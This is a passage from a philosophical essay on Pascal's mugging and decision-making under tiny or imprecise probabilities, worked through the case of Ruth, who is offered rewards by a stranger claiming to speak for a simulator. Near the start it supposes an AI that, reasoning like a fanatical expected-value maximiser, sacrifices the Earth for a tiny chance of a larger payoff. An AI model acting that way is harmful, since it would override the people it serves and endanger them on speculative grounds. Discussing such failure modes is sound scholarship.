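Yudkowsky worries that a standard way of assigning probabilities lets this happen. Formal versions of Occam's razor assign lower probabilities to hypotheses with longer descriptions, but a short description can specify a huge number. Suppose each extra symbol makes a hypothesis 100 times less likely. Adding one symbol to 9<sup>9</sup>, which is about 387 million, gives 9<sup>9<sup>9</sup></sup>, a number about 370 million digits long.

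Most people would laugh at the stranger and walk away. Yudkowsky was more concerned about an AI that calculated like this, since it might sacrifice the Earth for a tiny chance of saving more people somewhere else.

### Which of Ruth's credences is tiny?

Ruth may think there is a 1% chance that she is simulated, or a much higher one if she accepts Bostrom's simulation argument. A 1% chance isn't tiny, and people insure their houses against smaller risks. Her credence in the stranger's promise is another matter. She might arrive at it like this:

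| | Chance | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| She is simulated | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| If so, the simulator rewards people for what they do | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| If so, this stranger speaks for it | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a quadrillion |
| If so, it will pay in full | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

Nearly all of the fall comes in the third row. People can easily confuse the top of the table with the bottom. The stranger wants Ruth to make this mistake and take his offer seriously because she might well be simulated. A sceptic might make the opposite mistake and dismiss every argument about simulators as a Pascal's mugging. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Pascal's mugging* warns that people sometimes use the term for any case with high stakes, when the probability must also be very small.

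If Ruth thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a simulator will reward her gift with 20,000 happy days, her expected reward is 20 happy days, and she gives up about ten to get it. She may have got the numbers wrong, but she can weigh this offer as she would any other gamble. The remedies that follow are meant for the stranger's promise.

### A ceiling on value

One remedy is to treat value as bounded. More happy days are always better, but each adds less than the one before, and the total never passes a ceiling. Suppose Ruth's ceiling is 10 million units, where one ordinary happy day is worth about one unit. The stranger's promise is then worth at most 10 million units, and a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of it is worth at most a billionth of a unit. She keeps her $1,000, and he can't change her mind by promising more. With this ceiling, she would never give up ten happy days for a less than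 one in a million chance of any reward, however large.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe what this costs. Suppose 10 billion happy years would take Ruth extremely close to her ceiling, and she has to choose between two bets on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 10 billion happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Bet B | 10<sup>80</sup> happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

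She has to choose A. The extra years in B are worth almost nothing to her, so one more second of misery outweighs them. This conclusion is hard to accept, even though none of the probabilities here is small.

To resist Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens to kill people, Ruth also needs a limit on how bad an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible, because another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of it.

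A ceiling on value doesn't rule out every long shot either. In another of their examples, everyone lives in a utopia, but historians can't quite rule out that the past was secretly horrible. If the past was good, the world's value is already near the ceiling, so helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. It may therefore be better to choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the past was horrible.

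In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) raises another problem for people who add up everyone's welfare and then cap the total. Under this view, the right choice can be a gamble that is better for no one and worse for some.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise, he argues, people who maximise expected utility will sometimes end up poor and close to death for nothing. We live only once, and we don't face enough long-shot gambles for the rare wins to make up for the losses.

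According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Monton suggests a cut-off of 1 in 2 quadrillion. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, because that was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day, which sensible people ignore. His contemporary Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768. Ruth's credence in the stranger is below all three, so she keeps her money. But it is only a fifth of Monton's cut-off, so if the stranger does something slightly uncanny, her credence may rise above that cut-off, and she may have to pay him.

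The result of applying the cut-off also depends on how Ruth divides up the possibilities. In a lottery with 10 quadrillion tickets, each ticket's chance is below Monton's cut-off. If we ignore each of those chances, we have to conclude that nobody will win. Suppose the probability that some simulator rewards people for what they do is 1 in 1,000, which is above the cut-off. If Ruth splits that possibility into a trillion equally likely kinds of simulator, each has a probability of 1 in a quadrillion and still counts. But if she splits it into ten trillion kinds, each falls below the cut-off and she can ignore them all.

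Beckstead and Thomas describe a fix called tail discounting. Ruth ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. She sets aside the very best and worst, as long as the total probability at each end is below the cut-off, and uses them only to break ties. Her decision no longer depends on how finely she divides the possibilities.

But the rule still gives odd results near the cut-off. A chance of creating 10<sup>80</sup> good lives that falls just below the cut-off is no better than a chance of creating one that falls just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by a few trillionths of a percent. Just above the cut-off, a large enough prize can still outweigh any certain benefit. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of the rule, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts as extreme as the ones Monton wants to avoid or to circular preferences.

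Repeated choices are another problem for cut-offs. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100. Over 20,000 trips, that is about 1 in 2 million per trip, so someone who applied Buffon's cut-off to each trip would never wear a seatbelt. It seems better to treat wearing a seatbelt as one decision about all the trips, but then we need to know which choices to group together. If eight billion people each met a stranger like Ruth's, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one stranger was genuine would be about 1 in 1.25 million. Under Monton's cut-off, each person should ignore the offer, even though the combined chance is too large for humanity to ignore.

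Kosonen thinks money pumps are also a difficult challenge for cut-offs. A money pump is a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave her certain to lose. For example, Ruth uses Monton's cut-off and holds a ticket. If a die shows a six, the ticket gives her a 1 in a quadrillion chance of the stranger's 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Otherwise, it does nothing.

1. Before the roll, her chance of the prize is 1 in 6 quadrillion, so she ignores it. She pays a penny to swap the ticket for one that gives her a bar of chocolate on a six.
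2. If the die shows a six, the chance she gave up is now 1 in a quadrillion. That is above the cut-off, and the prize is enormous, so she pays another penny to swap back.

She has now paid two pennies for the ticket she started with. If the die shows anything else, she has paid a penny for nothing. She could avoid this by making a plan before the roll and sticking to it, but after a six she would have to refuse a trade that she should accept under her own rule.

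### Doubting that you have so much power

Robin Hanson suggested changing Ruth's beliefs rather than her values. If one person controls the fate of *N* others, then almost everyone in the story is one of the *N*. Before looking at any other evidence, Ruth should therefore put her chance of being in control at most at about 1/*N*. Yudkowsky later called this a leverage penalty.

Suppose the stranger's 1,000 quadrillion happy days would go to that many different people, one day each. The penalty alone reduces Ruth's credence in his promise to at most 1 in 1,000 quadrillion, so the expected benefit is at most one happy day, less than the ten she would give up. If he promises to help a thousand times as many people, her credence falls by a factor of a thousand and the expected benefit stays the same. Since she also has ordinary reasons to think he is lying, the expected benefit is actually far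 lower.

His original promise gave all the days to Ruth. To cover that promise, she would have to count days instead of people and ask how likely it is that today is the one day in such a long life that decides the rest.

The penalty has the opposite drawback to a cut-off, because it can make Ruth too hard to convince. Suppose she sees the stranger tear open the sky, which is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth than if he is lying. Her credence that he is telling the truth rises from 1 in 1,000 quadrillion to about 1 in a billion, so she still thinks he is almost certainly lying. With the numbers in Yudkowsky's example, no evidence a person could collect in a lifetime would be enough to convince her. As Yudkowsky noted, the penalty would also make us reject a well-supported scientific theory if the theory implied that we could affect enough people.

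The penalty also depends on how to count observers, which is disputed. Under the self-indication assumption, a more populous world gets extra weight, which exactly cancels the penalty and leaves the stranger's offer as tempting as before.

### The devil's 50,000 deals

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one unwelcome feature. In their story, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has a 0.1% chance of not working. You accept, and he keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the chance that the ticket works by 0.999.

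| Swaps made | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 700 | 10<sup>700</sup> | about 50% |
| 7,000 | 10<sup>7,000</sup> | about 0.09% |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |

Every swap looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them you will almost certainly die that night. A theory can respond in three ways:

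- It is *timid* if, at some point, it says that no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- It is *reckless* if it would give up any certain benefit, however good, for any chance of a large enough prize, however tiny the chance.
- It is *intransitive* if it says that A is better than B and B is better than C, but that A is not better than C.

There is no fourth option. If a theory isn't timid, then for any gamble there is a better one with a bigger prize and a slightly lower chance of winning. By starting with a guaranteed benefit and repeating this step, you can bring the chance of winning below any figure you like. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the guaranteed benefit, so the theory is reckless.

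Ceilings and cut-offs are both ways of being timid. The leverage penalty is neither timid nor reckless, because it is a claim about which probabilities Ruth should believe. If she somehow knew that the devil's odds were correct, she would still have to choose. Intransitivity, which Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave aside, exposes Ruth to another money pump. If she prefers each ticket to the one before, and the first to the last, she will pay for a series of trades that ends with the ticket she started with.

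They also have an argument against timidity that doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and on a timid theory this is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. Now suppose the raffle is changed so that a win saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 otherwise. That seems much better. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1,003</sup> people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who accepts the timid theory must therefore deny that at least one of these changes is an improvement, although each multiplies the number of people a win would probably save by ten and, at worst, saves one fewer person.

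Recklessness has its own problems. The St Petersburg game gives you a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A reckless agent who maximises expected value therefore prefers playing the game to any prize she could win from it, and would trade whatever she wins for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory faces a version of this problem, even if it doesn't use expected value, unless it denies that one gamble is at least as good as another when it does at least as well in every case.

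Under weak further assumptions, a reckless agent also prefers any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward, even a certain one. If the stranger offered Ruth eternal life, she would have to pay him unless she was completely sure he couldn't deliver it or knew a better way to pursue eternal life.

Ruth also can't easily compromise between the theories. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if she is unsure which theory is right and weighs them by expected utility, even a small credence in a reckless theory will make her reckless. The same thing happens in the evidentialist's wager, where the theory with the most at stake determines the choice.

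### The case for going all the way

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, you have $2,000 to give away. You can save one life for certain by buying bednets, or you can fund strange physics research with a minute chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. He argues that funding the research is better, and that this conclusion doesn't depend on assuming expected value theory.

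He first questions the intuition that fanaticism is absurd. People are bad at thinking about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate was 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If we treat a 1% risk as zero, we shouldn't put much trust in our intuitions about a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion.

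He then offers a version of the devil's deals, which he admits a critic might resist, and a dilemma he thinks is stronger. He supposes that a 1 in a quadrillion chance of saving lives is never better than certainly saving 1,000, no matter how many lives it might save, and asks whether it could be better than certainly saving one.

Suppose a large enough prize at that tiny chance could be better than saving one life for certain. If both the prize and the number of lives saved are multiplied by 1,000, the certain option becomes at least as good. The ranking has changed although the choice has the same structure, which Wilkinson finds unacceptable if every life has the same value. Now suppose instead that no prize at that chance could be better than even the smallest certain benefit. Then, as we saw near the cut-off, there must be two almost identical probabilities such that no prize at the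 lower one, however large, is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

Wilkinson next argues that if the total value of the world has a ceiling, the importance of saving someone now depends on how much value there has already been. If the ancient Egyptians had better lives than we thought, the world is nearer its ceiling and a rescue today matters less. You might therefore have to learn about ancient Egypt before choosing between the bednets and the research, even though neither choice affects anyone who lived there. He argues that every theory that rejects fanaticism faces some version of this problem, and that many also fail to rank two options even when we already know how we would rank them if we learned more.

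These are strong arguments about moral value, but they do less to support the offer to Ruth. Monton points out that we live only once, and Wilkinson agrees that this seems a good reason to reject fanaticism in choices about one's own life. He thinks it is a weaker reason in ethics, because so many people make moral choices that some of their long shots will eventually succeed. So even Wilkinson gives Ruth some reason to refuse if the stranger is promising the happy days to her, though her choice is harder if he is promising them to other people.

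Kosonen questions whether long shots eventually succeed. In her story, Satan tosses a biased coin once every 50 years. If it ever lands heads, he will create an astronomical number of happy planets, but each time it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers 50 years of agony. There will be 20 million tosses, and the chance of even one head is far smaller than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>. The prize is so large that accepting still has the higher expected value every time, so people keep accepting, suffer for a billion years and almost certainly get nothing. Satan makes the same offer on other planets, where people also accept, and almost certainly nobody on any planet ever wins.

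Some writers conclude that the theory has broken down. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, treats decision theory as something people can put aside when it leads to terrible choices about huge values. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, compares it to a theory in physics that works well in ordinary conditions but fails at extremely high speeds. But physicists have a better theory for high speeds, which they can use to work out when the older one is safe. There is no agreed replacement for expected value that Ruth could use to work out how large a promise has to be before she should stop calculating.

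Even if Ruth follows expected value all the way, she doesn't have to pay the stranger. She can spend her $1,000 only once, and other people can also offer her a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. If the stranger's offer has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of producing that benefit and a research project has a 1 in a trillion chance of producing the same one, the project is 10,000 times better. But this comparison depends on telling those two probabilities apart, and Ruth has no evidence that would let her do that.

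## How should an agent choose when it cannot put a number on the possibilities?

So far we have made up Ruth's numbers for her. A real person who wonders about simulators has to find her own, and she faces three obstacles: the evidence doesn't fix a probability, nobody has a complete list of possible simulators, and a human mind can't compute what a far greater mind would do.

### Why the calculation fails

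Ruth has little evidence on which to base a number. Our estimate of how many histories a friendly AI would simulate for each real one ranged from 0.00005 to 250,000, and she can't observe anything that would show her which end is nearer the truth. If she settles on a 2% credence that a simulator will reward her, someone with the same evidence can settle on 0.1%, and neither can point to a mistake in the other's reasoning.

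Even a good estimate for every simulator on Ruth's list would leave out the ones she hasn't thought of. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) is about altruists who want to improve the whole future, but Ruth is in much the same position. She has heard of AIs that might resurrect the dead, study history, train minds or look for trading partners. Everything she hasn't heard of goes into what DiGiovanni calls the catch-all, and she can't calculate its effect because she doesn't know what is in it.

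Ruth also can't assume that the catch-all resembles her list. DiGiovanni points out that people tend to come up with hypotheses they find interesting, and that their reading and conversations filter the rest. A simulator who rewards kindness is more interesting than one who is studying drains, and it resembles gods that people already know. Ruth's list may therefore contain far more judges than a fair sample would.

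The hypotheses on the list are also vague. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an unaligned AI takes over. It might turn everything it can reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of the reachable universe. Someone could give these versions weights of 80% and 20%, or 20% and 80%, and the description "an unaligned AI takes over" gives no reason to prefer either weighting. "An AI that trains minds" is just as vague, since the AI might be training them to be kind, obedient or ruthless.

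Suppose someone gives Ruth the complete source code of her simulator, so that she is missing no facts. She still can't tell what it will do, because running the code takes far more computation than her brain can manage. The answer follows from the code, just as the ten-billionth digit of pi follows from the definition of pi. Standard probability theory doesn't cover this case, because it assumes an agent who knows everything that follows from her beliefs. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a method for assigning credences to unproved mathematical statements, but it guarantees good credences only in the long run, after an enormous amount of computing. For a digit of pi, Ruth can give each numeral a 1 in 10 chance, because each turns up about equally often in the digits people have computed. She can't do the same for her simulator, because nobody has a comparable record of what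 superintelligences decide.

Some things about a greater mind are easy to predict. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the moves, but she knows the grandmaster wants to win, so she can predict that she will lose. But whether Ruth should give depends on what her simulator wants, and she doesn't know what that is.

### Do rival simulators cancel out?

A popular way to avoid all this is the "many gods" reply to Pascal's wager. If rewarding and punishing simulators cancel out, Ruth can ignore both. She doesn't need to know how likely either is, only that they are equally likely.

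The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), draws a distinction about the distant effects of ordinary acts that helps to test this argument. If you help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds. That changes which children they conceive, and one of their descendants may be a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. The actual effects of such acts don't cancel out. They behave like a random walk, in which each step goes up or down by chance. After 10,000 steps of one unit, the walker is on average about 80 units from where she started, and that average grows with more steps.

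These unforeseeable effects do cancel in expectation, though. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which leaving her on the kerb does. You should therefore have the same credence in both, so the possibility of a dictator doesn't affect your decision. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

Her argument needs some version of the principle of indifference, which tells us to give equal credence to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book with a plain cover from a shelf. Your credence that the book is red will be 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if you divide them into ten colours. Similarly, Ruth's credence that her simulator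 likes generosity will be 1/2 if the options are that it does or doesn't, but 1/4 if the options are that it likes generosity, thrift, honesty or skill at chess. Greaves admits that nobody has stated exactly when the principle applies, but she thinks it clearly does when each story has a precise counterpart.

Complex cluelessness, by contrast, arises when we have some reasons to think that one act's hidden consequences would be much better than another's, other reasons to think they would be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's main example is giving money for bednets. The nets save children from malaria, but saving children also changes the size of the population, which may matter more in the long run than the lives saved. Some people argue that the world has too many people and others that it has too few. These arguments rest on different facts,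 so they don't mirror each other, and Greaves says that no plausible principle requires equal credence in both sides just because the debate is unsettled.

The kind of problem Ruth faces depends on what she is considering doing. Suppose she wonders whether a simulator wants her to put her left shoe on first. For any reason she can think of to start with the left, there is an equally good reason to start with the right. These reasons cancel out, so she can start with either shoe.

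Generosity is different. An AI that is training minds for its own use might want cooperative ones, and civilisations that last long enough to run simulations may have had to learn to share. But a simulator might instead want minds that aren't swayed by speculative rewards, and would mark Ruth down for giving in the hope of one. A simulator that was reconstructing history might restart any copy who gave when the original didn't. These reasons aren't mirror images of each other, so this is complex cluelessness, and Ruth has no grounds for saying that the possible simulators cancel out exactly.

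The cancelling argument fails, but that doesn't give the agent a reason to obey anyone, because even if the two chances differ, the rewarding simulator may not be the more likely one.

DiGiovanni argues that once Ruth learns something new, she can't treat her ignorance of the simulators in the catch-all as a reason to think they cancel out. Suppose she hears for the first time of a simulator that looks for minds that can't be bribed. There may be more like it that she hasn't heard of, so she should be a little more pessimistic about the rest of the catch-all. How much more depends on how likely she was to come across this idea if such simulators were common, and how likely if they were rare, and she has no way to estimate either.

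DiGiovanni's later summary, also called *Cluelessness* (2026), sets out his whole argument and answers its critics. In the discussion after it, someone objected that if new information shows which way our estimates are biased, we should correct them and carry on. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions at once and that it is unclear what the overall correction should be, which doesn't mean that no correction is needed.

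### A range instead of a number

If Ruth can't defend a single probability, she can represent her belief by a set of probabilities, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. Weatherson suggested this for Dr Evil. Ruth then has to decide what to do when the best action depends on which probability in the set she uses.

Let giving be worth +10 to her under a simulator who rewards it, −10 under a simulator who punishes it, and −1 if she is unsimulated. (Simulators who don't care count as unsimulated here.) Keeping the money is worth 0. If *p* is the probability of a rewarding simulator and *q* the probability of a punishing one, the expected value of giving is

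10*p* − 10*q* − (1 − *p* − *q*) = 11*p* − 9*q* − 1.

Suppose the most Ruth can say is that *p* and *q* each lie somewhere between 0.001 and 0.2.

| *p* | *q* | Expected value of giving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | −2.79 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | +1.19 |

Whenever *p* and *q* are equal, giving has a negative value. But Ruth can't say they are equal, so she can't rule out the last row.

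The most permissive rule for such cases is *maximality*. It forbids an act only if some other act has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. Giving is better in the last row and keeping the money is better in the others, so maximality permits both. Greaves also considers a strict rule, which forbids an act if any probability in the set favours a different act, so whatever Ruth does is wrong. On a third view, there is no fact about which act is permissible. Greaves thinks this view best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable, though she isn't sure that the discomfort is rational.

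Two acts aren't necessarily equally good just because maximality permits both. If they were equally good, any small bonus for one would make it the better choice. But if a friend offers Ruth a bonus worth 0.5 for giving, the expected value of giving ranges from −2.29 to +1.69, and maximality still permits both acts.

Two other, more cautious rules do give Ruth an answer, and under both she should keep the money. The first is to choose the act whose worst expected value is highest. Giving could be as bad as −2.79, while keeping the money is always worth 0. The second is to minimise the largest possible regret, which is how far an act falls short of the best available act. Giving could fall short by 2.79, but keeping the money could fall short by only 1.19.

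Minimising regret has an odd feature, which is that an option nobody takes can change the answer. Suppose Ruth could also give $4,000, with four times as much to gain or lose. If giving turns out to be a good idea, she now has more to regret by keeping her money:

| | Greatest regret |
|---|---|
| Keep the money | 4.76 |
| Give $1,000 | 3.57 |
| Give $4,000 | 11.16 |

Under the rule, she should now give $1,000, although she has learned only that she could give more. She could avoid this by comparing the options only two at a time. In *Results*, a report on a 2026 competition for essays criticising DiGiovanni's argument, one judge favours exploring a rule of this kind. The judge concedes that the rule can rank options in a circle, but questions whether that is always a fault.

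All these rules depend on where the range ends. If Ruth lowers the top of her range for *p* from 0.2 to 0.09, the expected value of giving is negative across the whole range, and even maximality requires her to keep the money. She doesn't need a precise probability, only confidence that *p* is below 1/11. Unlike the cut-offs in the previous section, this limit comes from what she stands to gain and lose, and it doesn't treat any probability as zero.

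### What a threat does to the cautious rules

The cautious rules may not protect Ruth from people who make wild claims about simulators. Suppose the rewarding simulator also imposes a loss of 30 on anyone who keeps the money. Keeping it is then worth −30*p*, which is between −0.03 and −6, while the value of giving hasn't changed.

| | Give | Keep the money |
|---|---|---|
| Worst expected value, no threat | −2.79 | 0 |
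| Worst expected value, with the threat | −2.79 | −6 |
| Greatest regret, no threat | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| Greatest regret, with the threat | 2.76 | 7.19 |

She should now give under both rules, even though she has no new evidence that this simulator exists. Someone has only described it as crueller than before. The threatened loss doesn't have to be as large as 30 to change her choice. About 8 is enough under the regret rule, and about 14 under the worst-case rule.

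Anyone who wants her to keep the money can do the same. If the simulator who punishes giving takes 60 from her instead of 10, the worst expected value of giving falls to −12.79 and both rules switch back to keeping the money. The advice therefore depends on who describes the worst punishment, much as Dr Evil's safety depended on who had built the most brains.

Someone with a single probability is also open to threats, but only to bigger ones. If Ruth puts *p* and *q* at exactly 1%, she gives in only when the threatened loss is above 98. Under the worst-case rule she gives in at 14, because she multiplies the loss by 0.2, as though the highest probability she couldn't exclude were the correct one.

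Maximality is much less sensitive to the size of the threat. With a threatened loss of 30, it still permits both acts. But if the loss rises above about 2,800, giving is better even when *p* is 0.001 and *q* is 0.2, so maximality requires Ruth to give. She can avoid this only if her range goes down to zero, and then no threat could ever require her to give, however good the evidence for the rest of the range. A mugger who can name any number can therefore control the verdict of every rule in this section, as long as Ruth's lowest probability for his story stays above zero as his threats grow.

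She could instead adopt a policy of refusing all threats, as we saw with Roko's basilisk. She would need a separate reason for that policy, because none of these rules distinguishes a loss that someone threatens from a loss that simply happens.

### The case for a single best guess

Many decision theorists think Ruth should pick a single probability instead of a range. Greaves describes a sceptic who holds that a rational person settles on a precise credence by whatever means she can, then does whatever has the highest expected value. On this view, two people with the same evidence might choose different numbers, but neither would have any reason to feel unsure what to do.

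The sceptic can appeal to complete class theorems, which the statistician Abraham Wald first proved in the 1940s. Call a policy wasteful if some other policy does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. The theorems show, roughly, that any policy that isn't wasteful maximises expected value for *some* assignment of probabilities to the situations. So if no single assignment fits Ruth's behaviour, her policy is wasteful.

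But the theorems don't determine which assignment she should use. Giving maximises expected value if *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.001, but keeping the money does if both are 0.05. Neither act is wasteful, so the theorems allow both. They imply that her choices should look afterwards as if she had a precise probability, and she can arrange that without having one beforehand.

It's harder to arrange over a series of choices, as Elga showed in a paper of 2010. A stranger is pulling objects from a bag. So far he has produced a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste. How likely is it that the next object will be toothpaste? Suppose your credence is a range from 0.1 to 0.8, and someone offers you two bets, one straight after the other:

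- Bet A loses you $10 if the next object is toothpaste and wins you $15 if it isn't.
- Bet B wins you $15 if it is toothpaste and loses you $10 if it isn't.

If you take both bets, you are certain to make $5. Maximality lets you refuse bet A because its expected value is −$5 if the probability of toothpaste is 0.8, and it lets you refuse bet B because its expected value is −$7.50 if the probability is 0.1. If you refuse both, you turn down a certain $5, which no one with a single probability would do.

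A defender of ranges can reply that you should choose a plan for both bets together. Taking both beats refusing both by $5 under every probability, so maximality forbids refusing both. But this means that refusing A obliges you to take B, although B is the same bet whether or not you refused A. Critics think that only what lies ahead should count, an assumption DiGiovanni calls decision-tree separability. He finds it far less plausible than his own requirement that anyone who prefers an act for its consequences should have grounds for expecting those consequences to be better.

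Other arguments for precise probabilities are more practical. Soares and others object that any two acts must be comparable, since we always have to choose one. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't give us a reason for what we choose. Some defenders say that people who use precise probabilities make better decisions, but he thinks the defenders' standard for a better decision usually assumes precise probabilities already. Others say that our intuitions are at least slightly better than chance. He replies that we don't know how to weigh this slight advantage against signs of bias in various directions.

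Ruth might compromise by averaging her range. DiGiovanni objects that this only brings back the arbitrary precision she was trying to avoid. Two ways of averaging can both look neutral but lead to different choices. Suppose the rewarding simulator threatens a loss of 20. If Ruth spreads her weight evenly between 0.001 and 0.2, the averages of *p* and *q* are both about 0.1, and giving comes out ahead by 1.21. If she instead spreads it evenly over orders of magnitude, so that the stretch from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as the stretch from 0.01 to 0.1, the averages are about 0.038, and keeping the money comes out ahead by 0.17.

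In 2020 the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued that a donor who uses ranges and maximality, and who takes the distant future into account, isn't required to prefer a charity that hands out bednets to one that grants the wishes of seriously ill children. In his view, we have no compelling decision theory that restores the usual ranking without understating how uncertain we are. Many people will take this as a sign that maximality is too permissive. DiGiovanni replies that we can't simply see which act has better total consequences. We have to add them up, and he doesn't trust a strong feeling about the total when the consequences are this complicated.

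The strongest objection to ranges is that they need arbitrary numbers too. We saw that Ruth's verdict changes if the top of her range is 0.09 instead of 0.2, and she has no more evidence for one limit than for the other. DiGiovanni concedes that such limits are arbitrary. He made up the numbers in his own example, in which work on keeping AI systems under control lowers the chance of a lasting AI takeover by up to two percentage points or raises it by up to one. He defends ranges only as the least bad way to describe a vague state of mind. Ranges are mainly useful to Ruth for testing whether her choice depends on where she sets the limits, which a precise best guess would hide. If every limit she can take seriously leads to the same act, she can stop there.

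Greaves offers some comfort to people who just choose. We face the same kind of problem when deciding which job to take, whether to have children or whether to give up caffeine. There are serious reasons on both sides and no accepted way to weigh them, yet we would worry about a person who could never choose. If it's reasonable to choose anyway in those cases, perhaps it's reasonable with simulators. DiGiovanni thinks there is a principled difference. Two acts become incomparable when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and we know much more about jobs than about how the cosmos as a whole will turn out. Ruth's simulators are more like the cosmos than like jobs, because she has never seen one and has no past cases to learn from.

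### Can Ruth just act as if she had a number?

Several people in the 2026 discussion argued that Ruth should follow her best guess without first settling whether anyone can compare the options. If nobody can, they said, it doesn't matter what she does, and if somebody can, her best guess is worth following.

The view that the options are incomparable gives Ruth a range of values for giving. This short cut would work if that view instead treated the options as equally good, which would make the value zero. Suppose her best guess is that giving is worth +0.3, and she has a credence of one half that best guesses are meaningful here and one half that the value of giving is anywhere from −2.79 to +1.19. Combining the two gives a range from about −1.24 to +0.75. Because that range includes both negative and positive values, she still can't tell whether to give. The short cut therefore depends on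 how good her reasons are for ignoring the lower end.

*A case for ignoring unawareness*, an entry in the same competition, looks for such reasons and recommends preferring simple, robust arguments to complicated ones on pragmatic grounds. The argument that $1,000 will help a hospital's patients is short and familiar. The argument that a simulator will reward the gift requires a simulator who exists, notices the gift, approves of it and rewards it. If each of those four steps has an even chance of being right, the argument has a 1 in 16 chance. This favours setting the simulator aside, but it doesn't prove that the simulator is unimportant, because there may be very many complicated arguments and their effects may not cancel. DiGiovanni would also ask for evidence that simple arguments lead to better consequences on this scale, since their success in everyday life doesn't show that they do.

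### Setting the simulators aside

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common-sense idea that one should set aside the consequences one is clueless about and decide based on the rest. The paper calls this bracketing, and it divides consequences by who benefits. Suppose Ruth is sure that her $1,000 would help some patients and has no idea how it would affect anyone else. She can set aside the effects on everyone else and give the money for the patients' sake.

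Kollin and colleagues develop two versions of bracketing. In the "bottom-up" version, the agent sets aside the beneficiaries it is clueless about. In the "top-down" version, it looks for the largest groups it is *not* clueless about and does what is best for them. The two versions can rank acts differently. The bottom-up version sometimes ranks an act above another that does at least as well in every possible situation and better in some, which is hard to defend. The top-down version avoids this. Both can produce circular rankings, though Kollin and colleagues argue that a natural extension of bracketing to a series of choices stops anyone from exploiting this to leave the agent worse off. They conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to influence the distant future.

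Bracketing assumes that there is a right way to divide up the consequences. Dividing them by person is natural when an altruist is choosing between charities. It is less helpful to a selfish Ruth, who cares only about herself and doesn't know whether she is simulated. If she considers only the unsimulated Ruth and sets the simulated ones aside, she keeps her money. But she could just as well consider only the copies whose simulators reward giving, since she knows how giving affects them, and in that case she gives. Bracketing helps her only if she has an independent reason to prefer the first division.

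An agent who sets consequences aside can also follow other standards. DiGiovanni addresses his argument to people who want to do the most good for everyone, and he says that values such as honesty and compassion can still guide them when they are clueless about the total effect of their actions. One commenter suspected that the arguments for cluelessness would undermine these standards too. That is plausible for a rule like "do whatever will make people more honest in the long run", which requires a forecast, but less so for "don't lie", because Ruth can tell whether she is lying without knowing who is simulating her.

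### Deferring the question and keeping options open

An agent could also leave the question to someone who knows more, such as a later generation, a wiser institution or, in some proposals, a friendly AI. Ruth could put her $1,000 in a trust and let its managers decide in a century whether simulators matter.

Under ideal conditions, waiting is better than giving now or never giving. Suppose Ruth could learn for certain whether she is in a simulation, and of which kind, and could still choose afterwards. She would give only if a rewarding simulator was running her, so waiting is worth 10*p*, or between 0.01 and 2. That is more than either alternative is worth at every probability in her range, so she doesn't need a best guess to see that waiting is better.

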